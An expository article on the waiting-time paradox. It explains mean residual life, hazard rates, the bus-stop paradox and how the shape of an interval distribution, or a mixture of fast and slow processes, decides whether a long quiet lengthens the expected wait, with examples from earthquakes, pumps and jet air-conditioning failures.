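# The waiting-time paradox: when a longer wait means a longer expected wait still to come

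## What the question asks and the terms it needs

The waiting-time paradox concerns events that recur at irregular times, such as earthquakes, wars and machine breakdowns. For some of them, the expected remaining wait grows as time passes without an event. In 1989, three geophysicists, Davis, Jackson and Kagan, published "The longer it has been since the last earthquake ..." They found that the answer could be yes. In 1997, Sornette and Knopoff showed in *The Paradox of the expected Time until the Next Earthquake* that the answer depends on how the times between earthquakes vary.

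A yes is hard to accept because most people assume that a late event is overdue. For earthquakes, they have a physical reason to think so. As the plates move, strain builds on the fault, so each quiet year should bring the rock nearer to breaking. Kagan and Jackson (1991), in *Seismic Gap Hypothesis*, state and then reject the formal version, that on certain faults and plate boundaries the hazard increases with the time since the last large earthquake. Informal versions are common in writing about California. The southeastern end of the San Andreas Fault last broke in a major earthquake around 1680, and LibreTexts' *The Seismic Gap Theory* quotes a paleoseismologist (someone who dates old earthquakes from traces in the ground) who called it "nine and a half months pregnant". Vasquez (2021), in *Overdue?*, notes that the state's three major faults should produce a major earthquake three or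 four times a century, yet the last one came in 1918.

People who have taken a course in probability tend to give a different answer. A roulette wheel that has missed red ten times in a row is no more likely to land on red on the next spin. They argue that if earthquakes are random in the same way, the time since the last one doesn't help predict the next, and calling an earthquake "overdue" is the gambler's fallacy.

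If the answer to the 1989 question is yes, both views are wrong, because the longer it has been since the last event, the longer the expected wait until the next. The claim is about what a forecaster should expect, given how much the intervals vary and how long the current one has lasted. It can be true even if the quiet does not make a fault any safer.

### Intervals, hazard and the remaining wait

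An old textbook example illustrates most of the terms. It lists thirty running times, in hours, between failures of an air-conditioning system. Each running time is an *interval*, the time between one event and the next. The shortest is 1 hour, the longest 261, and the mean 59.6. The *elapsed time*, written t, is the time since the last event. If the system last failed at noon yesterday and it is now noon, t is 24 hours.

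The *survival function*, S(t), is the probability that an interval lasts longer than t. In the list, twelve of the thirty intervals lasted longer than 50 hours, so S(50) = 0.4. Five lasted longer than 100 hours, so S(100) is about 0.17.

The *hazard rate*, h(t), is the chance of the event per unit of time, given that it has not happened yet. It equals p(t)/S(t), where p(t) is the probability density of the intervals, roughly the share of them that end at about length t. A simple estimate from a list is the number of failures in a stretch of running time divided by the hours the system ran in that stretch. This estimate is about 2.9 failures per hundred hours for the first 25 hours after a repair, and about 1.6 between the 50th and the 75th hour. On this record, a system that had already run for two days was less likely to fail in the next hour than one that had just been repaired.

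The quantity in the 1989 title is the *remaining wait*, m(t): the expected further time to the next event, given that t has already passed. Statisticians call it the mean residual life, and Guess and Proschan, in *Mean Residual Life*, trace its use back to the third century AD. If T stands for the length of an interval, the definition in Bradley and Gupta's *Limiting Behaviour of the Mean Residual Life* is

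m(t) = E[T − t | T > t].

m(t) is the mean length of the intervals that lasted longer than t, minus t. Dividing the area under the survival function beyond t by S(t) gives the same number, and is often easier when the distribution has a formula. Immediately after a repair, the expected remaining wait is the mean interval, 59.6 hours. The twelve intervals that passed 50 hours have a mean length of 125 hours, so m(50) is 75 hours. Five passed 100 hours (120, 120, 225, 246 and 261), with a mean of 194.4, so m(100) is 94.4 hours. The expected remaining wait therefore grows as the system runs.

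Corral observes in *Statistical Features of Earthquake Temporal Occurrence* that this seems odd, because the elapsed and remaining times add up to the interval, whose mean is fixed, yet both grow together. But the mean of 59.6 hours is for all thirty intervals, and after 50 quiet hours the current interval can no longer be one of the eighteen shortest. Each quiet hour uses up an hour of the wait, but it also raises the expected length of the whole interval by ruling out short ones. The expected remaining wait grows if that length rises by more than the time that has passed, and shrinks if it rises by less.

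The list is useful here for showing the arithmetic. Thirty intervals are too few to establish how air conditioners behave, and the figure for 100 hours is based on five of them.

The hazard rate depends only on the present instant, while the remaining wait depends on the whole future, a distinction Bradley and Gupta credit to Muth (1977). For example, a shop with good sales and two weeks left on a lease that the landlord won't renew has a low hazard of closing today, but the remaining wait until it closes is at most two weeks.

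In a *renewal process*, the intervals between events are independent draws from one distribution, so the process starts afresh after each event. An example is a lamp whose owner replaces every dead bulb with a new one from the same box, since the life of one bulb doesn't help predict the life of the next. The breakdowns of a car that a careless mechanic patches up each time don't form a renewal process, because old damage carries over. The *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean, measures how irregular they are. It is 0 for a clock that strikes exactly every hour and about 1.2 for the air-conditioning failures.

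### Clockwork and pure chance

The two intuitions about late events correspond to two simple renewal processes, and in each of them the matching intuition is exactly right.

If a fault breaks every 150 years without fail, the remaining wait is 150 years just after an earthquake and 50 years a century later. When every interval has the same length t₀, the remaining wait after t years is m(t) = t₀ − t, which falls by one year each year. A subway passenger reasons in roughly this way when they think that the longer they have waited, the closer the next train must be.

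A *Poisson process* is the opposite case, with events at a constant rate and no memory. In every short step of time the event has the same small chance of happening, whatever came before. The intervals then follow the exponential distribution, whose survival function is S(t) = e^(−λt), where λ is the rate, for instance the average number of events per year. Suppose that a time t has already passed. The probability that the quiet lasts for at least a further time u is

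S(t + u) / S(t) = e^(−λ(t + u)) / e^(−λt) = e^(−λu).

The elapsed time t cancels, leaving the survival function of a new interval, so the expected remaining wait is 1/λ, the mean interval, for every t.

*Waiting time distribution*, a tutorial on rf.mokslasplius.lt, illustrates this with students who arrive at random at an average of four per hour, so the mean interval between arrivals is 15 minutes. If the last student came 5 minutes ago, the expected wait for the next is still 15 minutes, not 10. Five minutes have passed, but they have also ruled out every interval shorter than 5 minutes, which raises the expected length of the whole interval from 15 minutes to 20.

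Sornette and Knopoff point out that no other distribution has this property. The result also assumes that the forecaster knows the rate, which is often reasonable for buses or students but usually isn't for great earthquakes, because the record may hold only a handful of events.

The table sets the two processes beside the air-conditioning record, with a mean interval of 59.6 hours in each case.

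| Elapsed time | Clockwork | Poisson process, known rate | Air-conditioning record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 59.6 hours | 59.6 hours | 59.6 hours |
| 50 hours | 9.6 hours | 59.6 hours | 75.0 hours |
| 100 hours | (already over) | 59.6 hours | 94.4 hours |

The last column shows the pattern described in the 1989 title. Outside seismology, Corral mentions the examples of newborn babies, mainly in poor countries, and private companies. Where many infants die early, a child who has survived the most dangerous period can expect to live more additional years than a newborn can. Similarly, a company that has survived for some time has better prospects than one that opened last week. Corral calls this pattern negative aging.

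### The bus-stop paradox is a different result

An older result shares the name "waiting-time paradox" and is also called the bus paradox or the inspection paradox. In it, a passenger who arrives at a bus stop at a random moment, without knowing when the last bus left, waits longer on average than half the mean gap between buses.

Suppose that half of the gaps last 5 minutes and half last 15, as in rf.mokslasplius.lt's *Waiting time paradox*. A 15-minute gap takes up three times as much of the day as a 5-minute gap, so three times as many passengers arrive during it. Three in four passengers therefore arrive during a long gap and wait 7.5 minutes on average, while one in four arrives during a short gap and waits 2.5 minutes on average. The mean wait is 0.75 × 7.5 + 0.25 × 2.5 = 6.25 minutes, longer than the 5 minutes one might guess by halving the mean gap of 10 minutes.

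The general formula comes from the same two steps. The chance of landing in a gap is proportional to its length T, and the wait within it averages T/2. The mean wait is therefore

E[T²] / (2E[T]),

where E stands for the average over all gaps. Masuda and Hiraoka (2020), in *Waiting-time paradox in 1922*, derive it in full. With the 5- and 15-minute gaps, E[T²] is (25 + 225)/2 = 125, and 125/20 is again 6.25.

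*The Inspector's Paradox* (2026) rearranges the mean wait into half the mean gap plus a second term, the variance of the gaps divided by twice their mean. Here that is 5 + 25/20 = 6.25. The extra wait comes from the second term, which is positive whenever the gaps vary. If every gap is the same, the paradox disappears, as Masuda and Porter (2020) note in *The Waiting-Time Paradox*. If the buses form a Poisson process, the second term is as large as the first, and the passenger waits a full mean gap on average.

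Real timetables can come close to that. On the evening of June 19, 1922, the physicist Torahiko Terada stood near Jimbocho station in Tokyo and wrote down when each tram passed. Masuda and Hiraoka reworked his figures and found a mean gap of 138.1 seconds, with a coefficient of variation of 0.93. The mean wait was 128.7 seconds, nearly twice the 69 seconds obtained by halving the mean gap. For the southbound trams alone, the mean wait (149.4 seconds) was longer than the mean gap (130.1 seconds). This was a single sample of about forty gaps, but the effect is as large as the formula predicts for trams that pass almost at random.

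In the example with 5- and 15-minute gaps, suppose the passenger also knows how long ago the last bus left. Just after a bus leaves, the expected remaining wait is 10 minutes, and it falls steadily to 5 as the five-minute mark approaches. If no bus comes then, the gap must be the long one, so the expected remaining wait jumps back to 10 minutes before falling steadily to zero. The bus-stop result of 6.25 minutes is the average of these remaining waits over the moments at which passengers arrive, so it doesn't answer the 1989 question, which is how the expected remaining wait changes as time passes.

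Corral describes the growing remaining wait as "a more dramatic version" of the bus-stop paradox. Both involve the extra weight of long intervals, but the bus-stop paradox can hold without the remaining wait growing. Suppose that bus gaps are equally likely to have any length from 0 to 20 minutes. A passenger arriving at random waits 6 minutes and 40 seconds on average, well over the 5 minutes that is half the mean gap, so the bus-stop paradox holds. Yet the expected remaining wait t minutes after the last bus is (20 − t)/2, which falls as t increases. Irregular gaps are therefore enough to produce the bus-stop paradox, but not enough to make the remaining wait grow.

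A longer wait can increase the expected remaining wait in three ways. The first is through the shape of the distribution. If very long intervals are common enough, a long quiet rules out so many short intervals that the expected remainder grows, even when the forecaster knows the distribution exactly. The second is mixing, where some intervals come from a fast process and others from a slow one, and a long quiet makes it more likely that the current interval came from the slow one. The third is learning. A forecaster who does not know the rate has to lower their estimate of it as the quiet continues, which can lengthen the expected wait even in a Poisson process.

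## How the shape of the distribution decides the answer

Suppose a forecaster knows the distribution of intervals exactly. After a time t with no event, their view of the distribution is unchanged, and they have learned only that the current interval is longer than t. This can lengthen or shorten the expected remaining wait, depending on the distribution, and a one-line equation separates the two cases.

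### When the remaining wait grows

With A(t) for the area under the survival function beyond t, the area formula for the remaining wait becomes

m(t) = A(t) / S(t), where A(t) = ∫ₜ^∞ S(u) du.

This works because, after a wait of t, the chance of waiting at least u longer is S(t + u)/S(t), and the mean of any waiting time is the area under its survival function.

As t increases, A(t) and S(t) both shrink. A(t) shrinks at the rate S(t), because each step forward cuts a strip of that height off its left edge. S(t) shrinks at the rate p(t), the density of the intervals. The quotient rule then gives

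m′(t) = [−S(t)·S(t) + A(t)·p(t)] / S(t)² = h(t)m(t) − 1,

since p(t)/S(t) is the hazard rate and A(t)/S(t) is the remaining wait. Here m′(t) is the rate at which the remaining wait changes, in years per year. The remaining wait therefore grows exactly when the hazard rate multiplied by the remaining wait is more than 1.

An example with a hundred faults shows why. All have been quiet for the same time, and each has a hazard of 2% a year and an expected remaining wait of 75 years, which makes 7,500 years in total. The next year uses up about 100 of those years, and two of the faults break. That leaves 7,400 years for the other 98, or 75.5 years each, so the expected wait has grown by half a year. The equation gives the same answer, 0.02 × 75 − 1 = 0.5. If the expected wait had been 40 years with the same hazard, the 98 survivors would have 3,900 years left, or 39.8 each, so the expected wait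 would have shrunk.

The air-conditioning record provides a rough check. After 50 hours of running, the mean remaining wait was 75 hours and the hazard was about 1.6 failures per hundred hours. Their product is 1.2, so the mean remaining wait should grow by about 0.2 hours per hour, or about 5 hours over the next 25. The eight intervals that passed 75 hours averaged 155.5 hours, so the mean remaining wait at that point was 80.5 hours, a rise of 5.5 hours.

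Engineers knew the identity well before seismologists took up the question. Guess and Proschan cite a 1961 paper by Watson and Wells on burn-in, the practice of running new components for a while so that the weak ones fail before anyone depends on them. Burn-in makes sense only if a component that survives it has a longer expected remaining life than a new one.

### A falling hazard is enough, but growth can start without one

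If the hazard stayed at its present level forever, the expected remaining wait would be 1/h(t), as in a Poisson process. The expected remaining wait m(t) grows when it is longer than this, which is the condition h(t)m(t) > 1. This must be true if the hazard falls from now on, because a lower hazard means a longer wait. Nair, Wierman and Zwart state in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails* that the expected remaining wait grows throughout if the hazard falls throughout, and shrinks throughout if the hazard rises throughout. Guess and Proschan give integrated circuits as an example of the first case.

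The converse is false. The remaining wait depends on the hazard over the whole future, so it can start to grow while the hazard is still rising, provided that the hazard will later fall far enough. Ramos, Achire Quispe and colleagues (2025), in *Objective Bayesian inference for the Dhillon distribution*, study a distribution that shows this neatly. Dhillon proposed it for electronic components, and they apply it to breakdowns of sugarcane harvesters. In a simple case, with time measured in medians (the median being the length that half of all intervals exceed), it has

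S(t) = 1/(1 + t²), h(t) = 2t/(1 + t²), m(t) = (1 + t²)(π/2 − arctan t).

Suppose the median is 100 years. The hazard starts at zero, climbs to a peak of 1% a year at year 100, and then declines. The expected remaining wait starts at 157 years, falls to 138 by year 43, and is back at 157 by year 100. It lengthens from year 43 to year 100 even though the hazard rises from 0.73% to 1% a year over that period.

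An event can become more likely even as its expected date moves further away. A system that survives its dangerous middle years may last for centuries, because the hazard is down to 0.38% a year by year 500. Those long survivals raise the mean well before the danger peaks. Someone who hears only that the event is becoming more likely, or only that its expected date is moving away, may draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

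Ramos and colleagues use a lemma that covers any distribution whose hazard h rises to a single peak and then falls, provided that h(0)m(0) is less than 1, where m is the expected remaining wait. The expected remaining wait then falls to a single minimum and grows afterward. This minimum must come before the hazard's peak. At the peak, the hazard is higher than at any later time, so the expected remaining wait must already be growing.

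### Irregular intervals and upper limits

For the remaining wait to grow from the very start, the intervals have to be at least as irregular as those of a Poisson process. The proof uses the area A(t) again. An interval of length T exceeds t by T − t if it is longer than t, and by nothing if it is shorter, and A(t) is the average of this excess over all intervals. Adding up the excess for one interval, from t = 0 to t = T, gives T²/2. So the total area under A(t) is half of E[T²], and since A(t) = S(t)m(t),

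E[T²] = 2 ∫₀^∞ S(t)m(t) dt.

If the expected remaining wait never drops below its starting value m(0), the mean interval, the right-hand side is at least 2m(0) times the area under S(t). That area is also m(0), so E[T²] is at least 2m(0)². Subtracting the square of the mean leaves a variance of at least m(0)², so the coefficient of variation is at least 1. Guess and Proschan report the corresponding upper bound, which they credit to Hall and Wellner. The coefficient of variation is at most 1 if a used component never has a longer expected life ahead of it than a new one.

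The coefficient of variation works as a quick test in only one direction. If it is below 1, the expected remaining wait can't grow from the start, though it may grow later. A coefficient above 1 doesn't guarantee early growth. In the case worked above, the distribution in the harvester study has infinite variance, yet its expected remaining wait at first falls by a full year for every year that passes.

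An upper limit on the length of intervals has a more drastic effect. If no interval can last longer than L, the remaining wait after time t can't exceed L − t, whatever the distribution's shape below L. With a mean of 100 years and a limit of 300, the expected wait starts at 100 years but is at most 50 after 250 quiet years. Any growth in the expected wait must therefore end, and the wait eventually falls to zero. Guess and Proschan give the example of how long people stay with an employer. Someone who has been there for four years will probably stay on longer than someone who arrived two months ago, but ageing and retirement eventually reverse the trend.

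### Sornette and Knopoff's classification

Davis, Jackson and Kagan reached their yes in 1989 by working numerical examples with one distribution, the lognormal. In 1993 Ward and Goes showed, also numerically, that another distribution, the Weibull, could give either answer. Sornette and Knopoff replaced the examples with a criterion that applies to any distribution with a finite mean. In the notation used here, the expected wait grows if

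A(t)·p(t) > S(t)².

Dividing both sides by S(t)² turns this into h(t)m(t) > 1, so it is the engineers' identity in another form.

They also express the expected remaining wait in terms of how fast A(t) shrinks, which makes the role of the tail (the long intervals at the far end of the distribution) easier to see. The remaining wait is the reciprocal of the yearly rate at which A(t) shrinks, so if that rate is 1% a year, the remaining wait is 100 years. For an exponential distribution the rate is the same at every t, so the remaining wait stays constant. If the rate slows as t increases, the remaining wait grows, and if it speeds up, the remaining wait shrinks. On their account, the answer depends in this exact sense on whether the tail falls off more slowly or more quickly than an exponential.

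The comparison settles what happens after a very long quiet. Just after an event, a different rule applies. At t = 0 the survival function is 1, the hazard is p(0) and the remaining wait is the mean interval, so

m′(0) = p(0) × (mean interval) − 1.

Sornette and Knopoff interpret 1/p(0) as an instantaneous estimate of the wait, based only on how often events follow each other immediately. If this estimate is shorter than the mean interval, the expected wait grows at first. If events never follow each other immediately, p(0) is zero and the expected wait falls by a full year, or very nearly, in the first quiet year. This is true of every such distribution, however heavy its tail.

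The next table gives the answer for each distribution at short and long elapsed times. It also shows the size of the effects by listing the remaining wait after 50, 100 and 200 quiet years, using a mean interval of 100 years in every row.

| Distribution | Short times | Long times | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic | falls | (none last) | 50 | 0 | – |
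| Uniform, 0 to 200 years | falls | (none last) | 75 | 50 | 0 |
| Half-Gaussian | falls | falls | 84 | 71 | 53 |
| Rayleigh (Weibull, exponent 2) | falls | falls | 65 | 46 | 28 |
| Exponential | constant | constant | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Weibull, exponent 1/2 | grows | grows | 200 | 241 | 300 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | falls | grows | 103 | 124 | 164 |
| Power law, exponent 3 | falls | grows | 50 | 50 | 100 |
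| Truncated power law, exponent 3 | grows | falls | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The half-Gaussian is the right-hand half of a bell curve centred on zero. Its expected remaining wait falls from the start, even though short intervals are the most common, because p(0) times the mean is only 2/π, or about 0.64. The initial fall is therefore about 0.36 years per year, and it continues because the tail of a bell curve drops away faster than an exponential.

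The Weibull distribution is the most convenient example because it can give either answer. Its survival function is exp(−(t/t₀)^k), where t₀ sets the timescale and the exponent k sets the shape, and its hazard is proportional to t^(k−1). When k is above 1, the hazard keeps rising and the expected remaining wait falls. The Rayleigh distribution is the case k = 2, and as k becomes very large the intervals become periodic. When k = 1, the distribution is exponential, and both the hazard and the expected remaining wait are constant. When k is below 1, the hazard keeps falling and the expected remaining wait grows. For k = 1/2, the expected remaining wait after time t is m(t) = 2t₀(1 + √(t/t₀)), so a fault with a mean interval of 100 years would have an expected remaining wait of 200 years after 50 years of quiet.

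Sornette and Knopoff write at one point that the expected remaining wait under a power law grows at all elapsed times, but their table correctly shows it falling at short ones. Their power law allows no intervals shorter than a minimum t₀, which is 67 years in the example above, so until t₀ has passed, the expected remaining wait falls by one year for every year that passes. The truncated power law has the same minimum, so its expected remaining wait falls until t₀, then rises, and finally falls again.

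A growing remaining wait is not the same as a "heavy tail" (one that eventually lies above every exponential curve). Nair and colleagues point out that some disciplines define heavy tails by this growth, and they argue against doing so. Their counterexample is the Burr family, which includes the harvester distribution. Its tail is heavy, yet with some settings its remaining wait falls at first. A mixture of exponentials has a light tail, but its remaining wait grows throughout.

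### Power laws: the wait grows in proportion to the quiet

The power law, or Pareto distribution, gives the cleanest version of the paradox. Above the minimum interval t₀, its survival function is

S(t) = (t₀/t)^μ,

where a smaller exponent μ means more very long intervals. If μ is more than 1, the area beyond t is A(t) = t·S(t)/(μ − 1). Dividing by S(t) leaves

m(t) = t/(μ − 1).

The expected remaining wait is a fixed multiple of the elapsed time. It is half the elapsed time when μ = 3, equal to it when μ = 2, and twice as long when μ = 1.5. The hazard is μ/t, so the product h(t)m(t) is μ/(μ − 1) at every t beyond the minimum, which is always more than 1.

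Nair and colleagues suggest unanswered email as an everyday example. Someone who hasn't replied after a few days will probably take much longer, if they reply at all. They contrast this with waiting for a restaurant table, where the other diners eventually finish.

When μ is 1 or less, very long intervals are so common that the mean is infinite and m(t) no longer exists. Sornette and Knopoff therefore use the whole distribution of the remaining wait instead of its mean. The chance that the quiet lasts for at least a further time u is (1 + u/t)^(−μ). This depends on the ratio of u to t but not on the minimum t₀, so the remaining wait scales with the time already elapsed. Its median is t(2^(1/μ) − 1). If μ = 1, then after ten quiet years the odds are even that the quiet will last at least ten more. If μ = 1/2, the value that Kagan and Knopoff used in short-term earthquake prediction in the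 1980s, the odds are even that it will last at least thirty more.

### The lognormal distribution turns round

The lognormal distribution matters most for the 1989 question, because Davis, Jackson and Kagan used it. Intervals are lognormal if their logarithms follow a bell curve. The spread σ is the standard deviation of those logarithms, so about two-thirds of intervals lie within a factor of e^σ of the median.

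Glaser (1978), in *Bathtub and Related Failure Rate Characterizations*, proves that the lognormal hazard rises to a single peak and then falls, whatever the value of σ. Because the hazard also starts from zero, the expected remaining wait must first fall and then grow. Guess and Proschan mention that a book by Gertsbakh and Kordonskiy had already plotted a lognormal remaining wait of this shape in 1969.

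The practical question is how long the quiet must last before the growth begins. Write M for the median and z for ln(t/M)/σ, and let φ and Φ be the density and the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. Then

m(t) = M·e^(σ²/2)·Φ(σ − z)/Φ(−z) − t and h(t) = φ(z)/(σt·Φ(−z)).

The turning point is where the product of the two is 1. It has no simple formula but is easy to find numerically. The following table gives it for a median interval of 100 years.

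| | σ = 0.21 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of the middle two-thirds of intervals | 81 to 123 years | 61 to 165 years | 37 to 272 years |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.21 | 0.53 | 1.31 |
| Remaining wait just after an event | 102 years | 113 years | 165 years |
| Elapsed time at which the remaining wait turns | 239 years | 140 years | 24 years |
| Remaining wait at the turn | 11 years | 55 years | 153 years |
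| Share of intervals that last that long | 1 in 61,000 | 1 in 4 | 92 in 100 |
| Elapsed time at which the hazard peaks | 250 years | 176 years | 62 years |

Sornette and Knopoff write that the turn comes at elapsed times of the order of the characteristic time, which for the lognormal is the median. This is defensible as an order of magnitude, since the turn lies between about a quarter of the median and two and a half medians in these three cases. It falls at the median itself only when σ is about 0.62. But the differences within that range matter to a forecaster. With σ = 1, nearly every interval outlasts the turn, so a growing expected wait is normal. With σ = 0.21, a fault would need about six million years to produce, on average, one quiet period long enough to reach the turn, so in practice the expected wait gets shorter as the quiet continues.

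Their approximation isn't much help in locating the turn, because they derived it for elapsed times far beyond the median. It puts the turn at e^(1−σ²) medians, which is 2.6, 2.1 and 1 for the three spreads in the table, while the true values are 2.4, 1.4 and 0.24. They also constructed an artificial distribution, chosen for its simple integrals, whose expected remaining wait turns at 0.35 of its characteristic time. The mean interval of that distribution is twelve characteristic times, so the turn comes after about 3% of a mean interval, and about 98% of intervals outlast it.

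For σ = 0.5, the hazard and the expected remaining wait again rise together between years 140 and 176, but only slightly. The hazard goes from 1.81% to 1.85% a year and the remaining wait from 55.1 to 55.8 years, so both would look flat to a forecaster with real data. For σ = 1, the joint rise is large enough to notice. Between years 24 and 62, the hazard rises from 0.65% to 0.84% a year and the remaining wait from 153 to 162 years.

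The growth after the turn also depends heavily on σ. After 500 quiet years, the remaining wait is 331 years for σ = 1 but only 77 years for σ = 0.5. Both waits keep growing without limit because the lognormal hazard falls towards zero. Bradley and Gupta show that if the hazard instead approaches a positive constant, the remaining wait approaches the reciprocal of that constant. This happens in the Brownian passage time model, a common alternative for earthquakes.

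### The part of the distribution that no record shows

So far we have assumed that the forecaster knows the whole distribution. In practice they have a list of past intervals, which gives the least information about the very long intervals that the answer depends on.

Calculating the remaining wait directly from the list doesn't solve the problem. Guess and Proschan give the calculation for 72 guinea pigs that a researcher had injected with tuberculosis bacteria. The animals' expected remaining life starts at 142 days, falls to 79 days by day 79, climbs to 208 days by day 249, and then falls to zero on day 598, when the last animal died. The 208-day peak is based on six animals. The final fall would appear in any data set, because the calculated remaining wait must reach zero at the longest recorded interval. A finite record therefore always looks as if intervals had an upper limit, whether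 or not they do. The air-conditioning record shows the same final fall, from 124 hours just after the 120-hour mark to 15 hours just after the 246-hour mark.

Fitting a formula to the list avoids the artificial limit, but the formula then determines the tail. Sornette and Knopoff show this with two power laws, one with a longest possible interval and one without. They had a physical reason for considering a limit: a very long quiet would store so much strain energy that the eventual earthquake would have to be larger than the region it occurs in. In their example the exponent is 3 and the limit is 100 times the shortest interval. After a wait of ten times the shortest interval, the expected remaining wait is 4.9 times the shortest interval with the limit and 5 times without it. With the limit, the expected remaining wait peaks at 14.3 times the shortest interval, when the elapsed time is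 a little under half the limit, and then falls. Without the limit, it keeps growing indefinitely. Only about 1 interval in 130,000 lasts long enough to reach that peak.

A much lower limit can be just as hard to detect. Suppose the shortest interval between large earthquakes is 50 years and the exponent is 3, and two forecasters disagree about whether intervals can exceed 250 years. They have a record of twenty intervals, which would cover about 1,500 years, exceptionally long for large earthquakes. Even if there is no limit, there is an 85% chance that none of the twenty intervals exceeds 250 years, so the record will probably not settle the argument. Once 200 years have passed since the last earthquake, the forecaster who assumes no limit expects to wait another 100 years, and the one who assumes a limit expects to wait 21. As the quiet continues, the first expected wait grows while the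 second shrinks.

More careful statistics would help only partly. Nair and colleagues, whose book partly covers estimating such tails, say no recipe for detecting them in data is perfect and advise using several methods side by side. Sornette and Knopoff call it "exceedingly dangerous" to extend a fitted distribution to very long intervals, where there are few observations, if any. The next long interval may overturn a limit inferred from the record, and choosing a distribution without a limit means making an assumption about intervals nobody has seen. On their view, a yes to the 1989 question after a long quiet is only a conjecture, because it requires knowing the distribution beyond the longest interval on record.

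## How mixing fast and slow processes lengthens the wait

A population's hazard can fall over time even when each member's hazard is constant. Suppose a city buys 2,000 pumps, half from a factory whose pumps last 10 years on average and half from a factory whose pumps last 100. Each pump fails at a constant rate, so its age doesn't affect how much longer it is likely to last. The pumps look alike and the city has lost the paperwork, so it can't tell which factory made which pump.

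### Two rates in one population

We can call the two kinds fast and slow. After 20 years, about 135 of the 1,000 fast pumps have yet to fail, compared with 819 of the slow ones. A pump that has run for 20 years without a failure therefore has a 819/954, or 86%, chance of being slow. Each surviving pump's chance of failing tomorrow is the same as on the day the city installed it, but the mix of surviving pumps has changed because most of the fast ones have failed.

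The expected remaining wait is the average of 10 and 100 years, weighted by the shares of fast and slow pumps among those that have not failed. It is 55 years at the start and, after 20 years without a failure, 0.14 × 10 + 0.86 × 100, or about 87 years. The last column of the table gives the *window probability*, the probability that the event happens within a stated period from now, here the next 10 years.

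| Elapsed time | Fast pumps left | Slow pumps left | Share slow | Hazard per year | Remaining wait | 10-year window probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 5.5% | 55 years | 36% |
| 10 years | 368 | 905 | 71% | 3.6% | 74 years | 25% |
| 20 years | 135 | 819 | 86% | 2.3% | 87 years | 17% |
| 50 years | 7 | 607 | 99% | 1.1% | 99 years | 10% |

The odds that a surviving pump is slow are e^(−t/100) to e^(−t/10), or e^(0.09t) to 1, and they double about every eight years. Within a few decades, the large majority of surviving pumps are slow. After 50 years, the expected remaining wait is close to 100 years and can barely rise further, because 100 years is the average wait for a slow pump.

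A new pump has an expected wait of 55 years until failure and a 36% probability of failing within 10 years. It is easy to get these figures wrong by averaging the rates instead of the waits. The average hazard of a new pump is 5.5% a year, and treating every pump as failing at that rate would give an expected wait of 18 years and a 10-year probability of 42%. The expected remaining wait m(t) changes at the rate m′(t) = h(t)m(t) − 1, where h(t) is the hazard. For a new pump, h(t)m(t) is 0.055 × 55, or about 3, so the expected remaining wait at first grows by about two years for every year that passes.

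A list of past intervals doesn't split half and half the way the pumps do. If the city repairs each pump so that it runs as before, a fast pump fails ten times for every failure of a slow one, and ten-elevenths of the intervals on a long list will come from fast pumps. The mean interval on that list is 18 years, so the expected remaining wait for an interval drawn from it starts much lower, but it still grows, to 44 years after 20 quiet years and 91 after 50. In any records pooled from several units, the units that fail most often are likely to dominate in the same way.

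### The mixture theorem

The example is a case of a general theorem. If the hazard of each component in a mixture never rises, the hazard of the mixture never rises either. A short proof of this also shows how fast the sorting happens.

Let type i make up a share pᵢ of the population at the start, with survival function Sᵢ(t) and hazard hᵢ(t). Its share among the survivors at time t is

wᵢ(t) = pᵢSᵢ(t) / S(t), where S(t) = Σ pᵢSᵢ(t).

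The hazard of the mixture is the average of the types' hazards with these shares as weights, h(t) = Σ wᵢ(t)hᵢ(t). As time passes, a type with an above-average hazard loses share and a type with a below-average hazard gains it. Differentiating the shares gives the exact rate, wᵢ′ = −wᵢ(hᵢ − h). Putting this into the derivative of h(t) leaves

h′(t) = Σ wᵢhᵢ′ − Σ wᵢ(hᵢ − h)².

The first term is the average slope of the types' own hazards, and the second is the variance of the hazards among the survivors. If no type's hazard rises, the first term is zero or negative. A variance can't be negative, so subtracting it can't raise the slope. The mixture's hazard therefore can't rise either, which proves the theorem.

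For the pumps, the first term is zero and the variance starts at (4.5%)², so the hazard at first falls by about 0.2 percentage points a year. It keeps falling, so the expected remaining wait keeps growing, by the rule for falling hazards that Nair and colleagues state.

How far the growth can go depends on the slowest members. Finkelstein and Esaulova (2005), in *Asymptotic behavior of mixture failure rates*, describe the usual principle, which is that the hazard of a mixture approaches that of its strongest group as the weaker ones die out. This is why the pumps level off at 100 years. They also treat populations with no strongest group, where the rates spread continuously down to zero. One convenient case is a gamma distribution of rates, a smooth single-humped or steadily declining curve over the positive numbers. If the mean rate is λ and the variance of the rates is v times λ², then

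h(t) = λ / (1 + vλt) and m(t) = (1/λ + vt) / (1 − v),

provided that v is less than 1. The remaining wait now grows along a straight line forever. Apart from the constant at the start, this is the power law of the previous section, built entirely from memoryless parts.

Their main theorem implies that, for units with constant rates, the hazard after a long quiet period depends only on how the number of units thins out as the rate approaches zero. This is awkward for a forecaster because the units that determine this hazard hardly ever produce an event, so they contribute the fewest entries to any record.

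### Air conditioners in a jet fleet

The thirty running times used earlier to illustrate the remaining wait come from Plane 7912, a Boeing 720 jet. It was one of the planes whose air-conditioning failures Frank Proschan, later the co-author of *Mean Residual Life*, analysed in 1963. His paper, *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, reprinted in *Technometrics* in 2000, set out to explain why the hazard seemed to fall with running time when he pooled the intervals from the whole fleet. Engineers expect machines to wear out, but the pooled data looked as if the equipment got better with use.

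Lindqvist (2006), in *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems*, recounts how Proschan resolved it. Proschan first tested the records of 17 air-conditioning systems for a tendency of later intervals to be longer or shorter than earlier ones. He combined the results into a single test and found no significant trend. From a similar test, he concluded that he could safely treat each plane's intervals as exponential, though perhaps with a different rate for each plane. He then applied a test that is sensitive to a falling hazard to all the intervals together. If every plane had shared one exponential distribution, a result as extreme as his would have had a probability of 0.007. The mixture theorem connects these findings, because pooling intervals from planes with constant but unequal hazards must produce a falling hazard.

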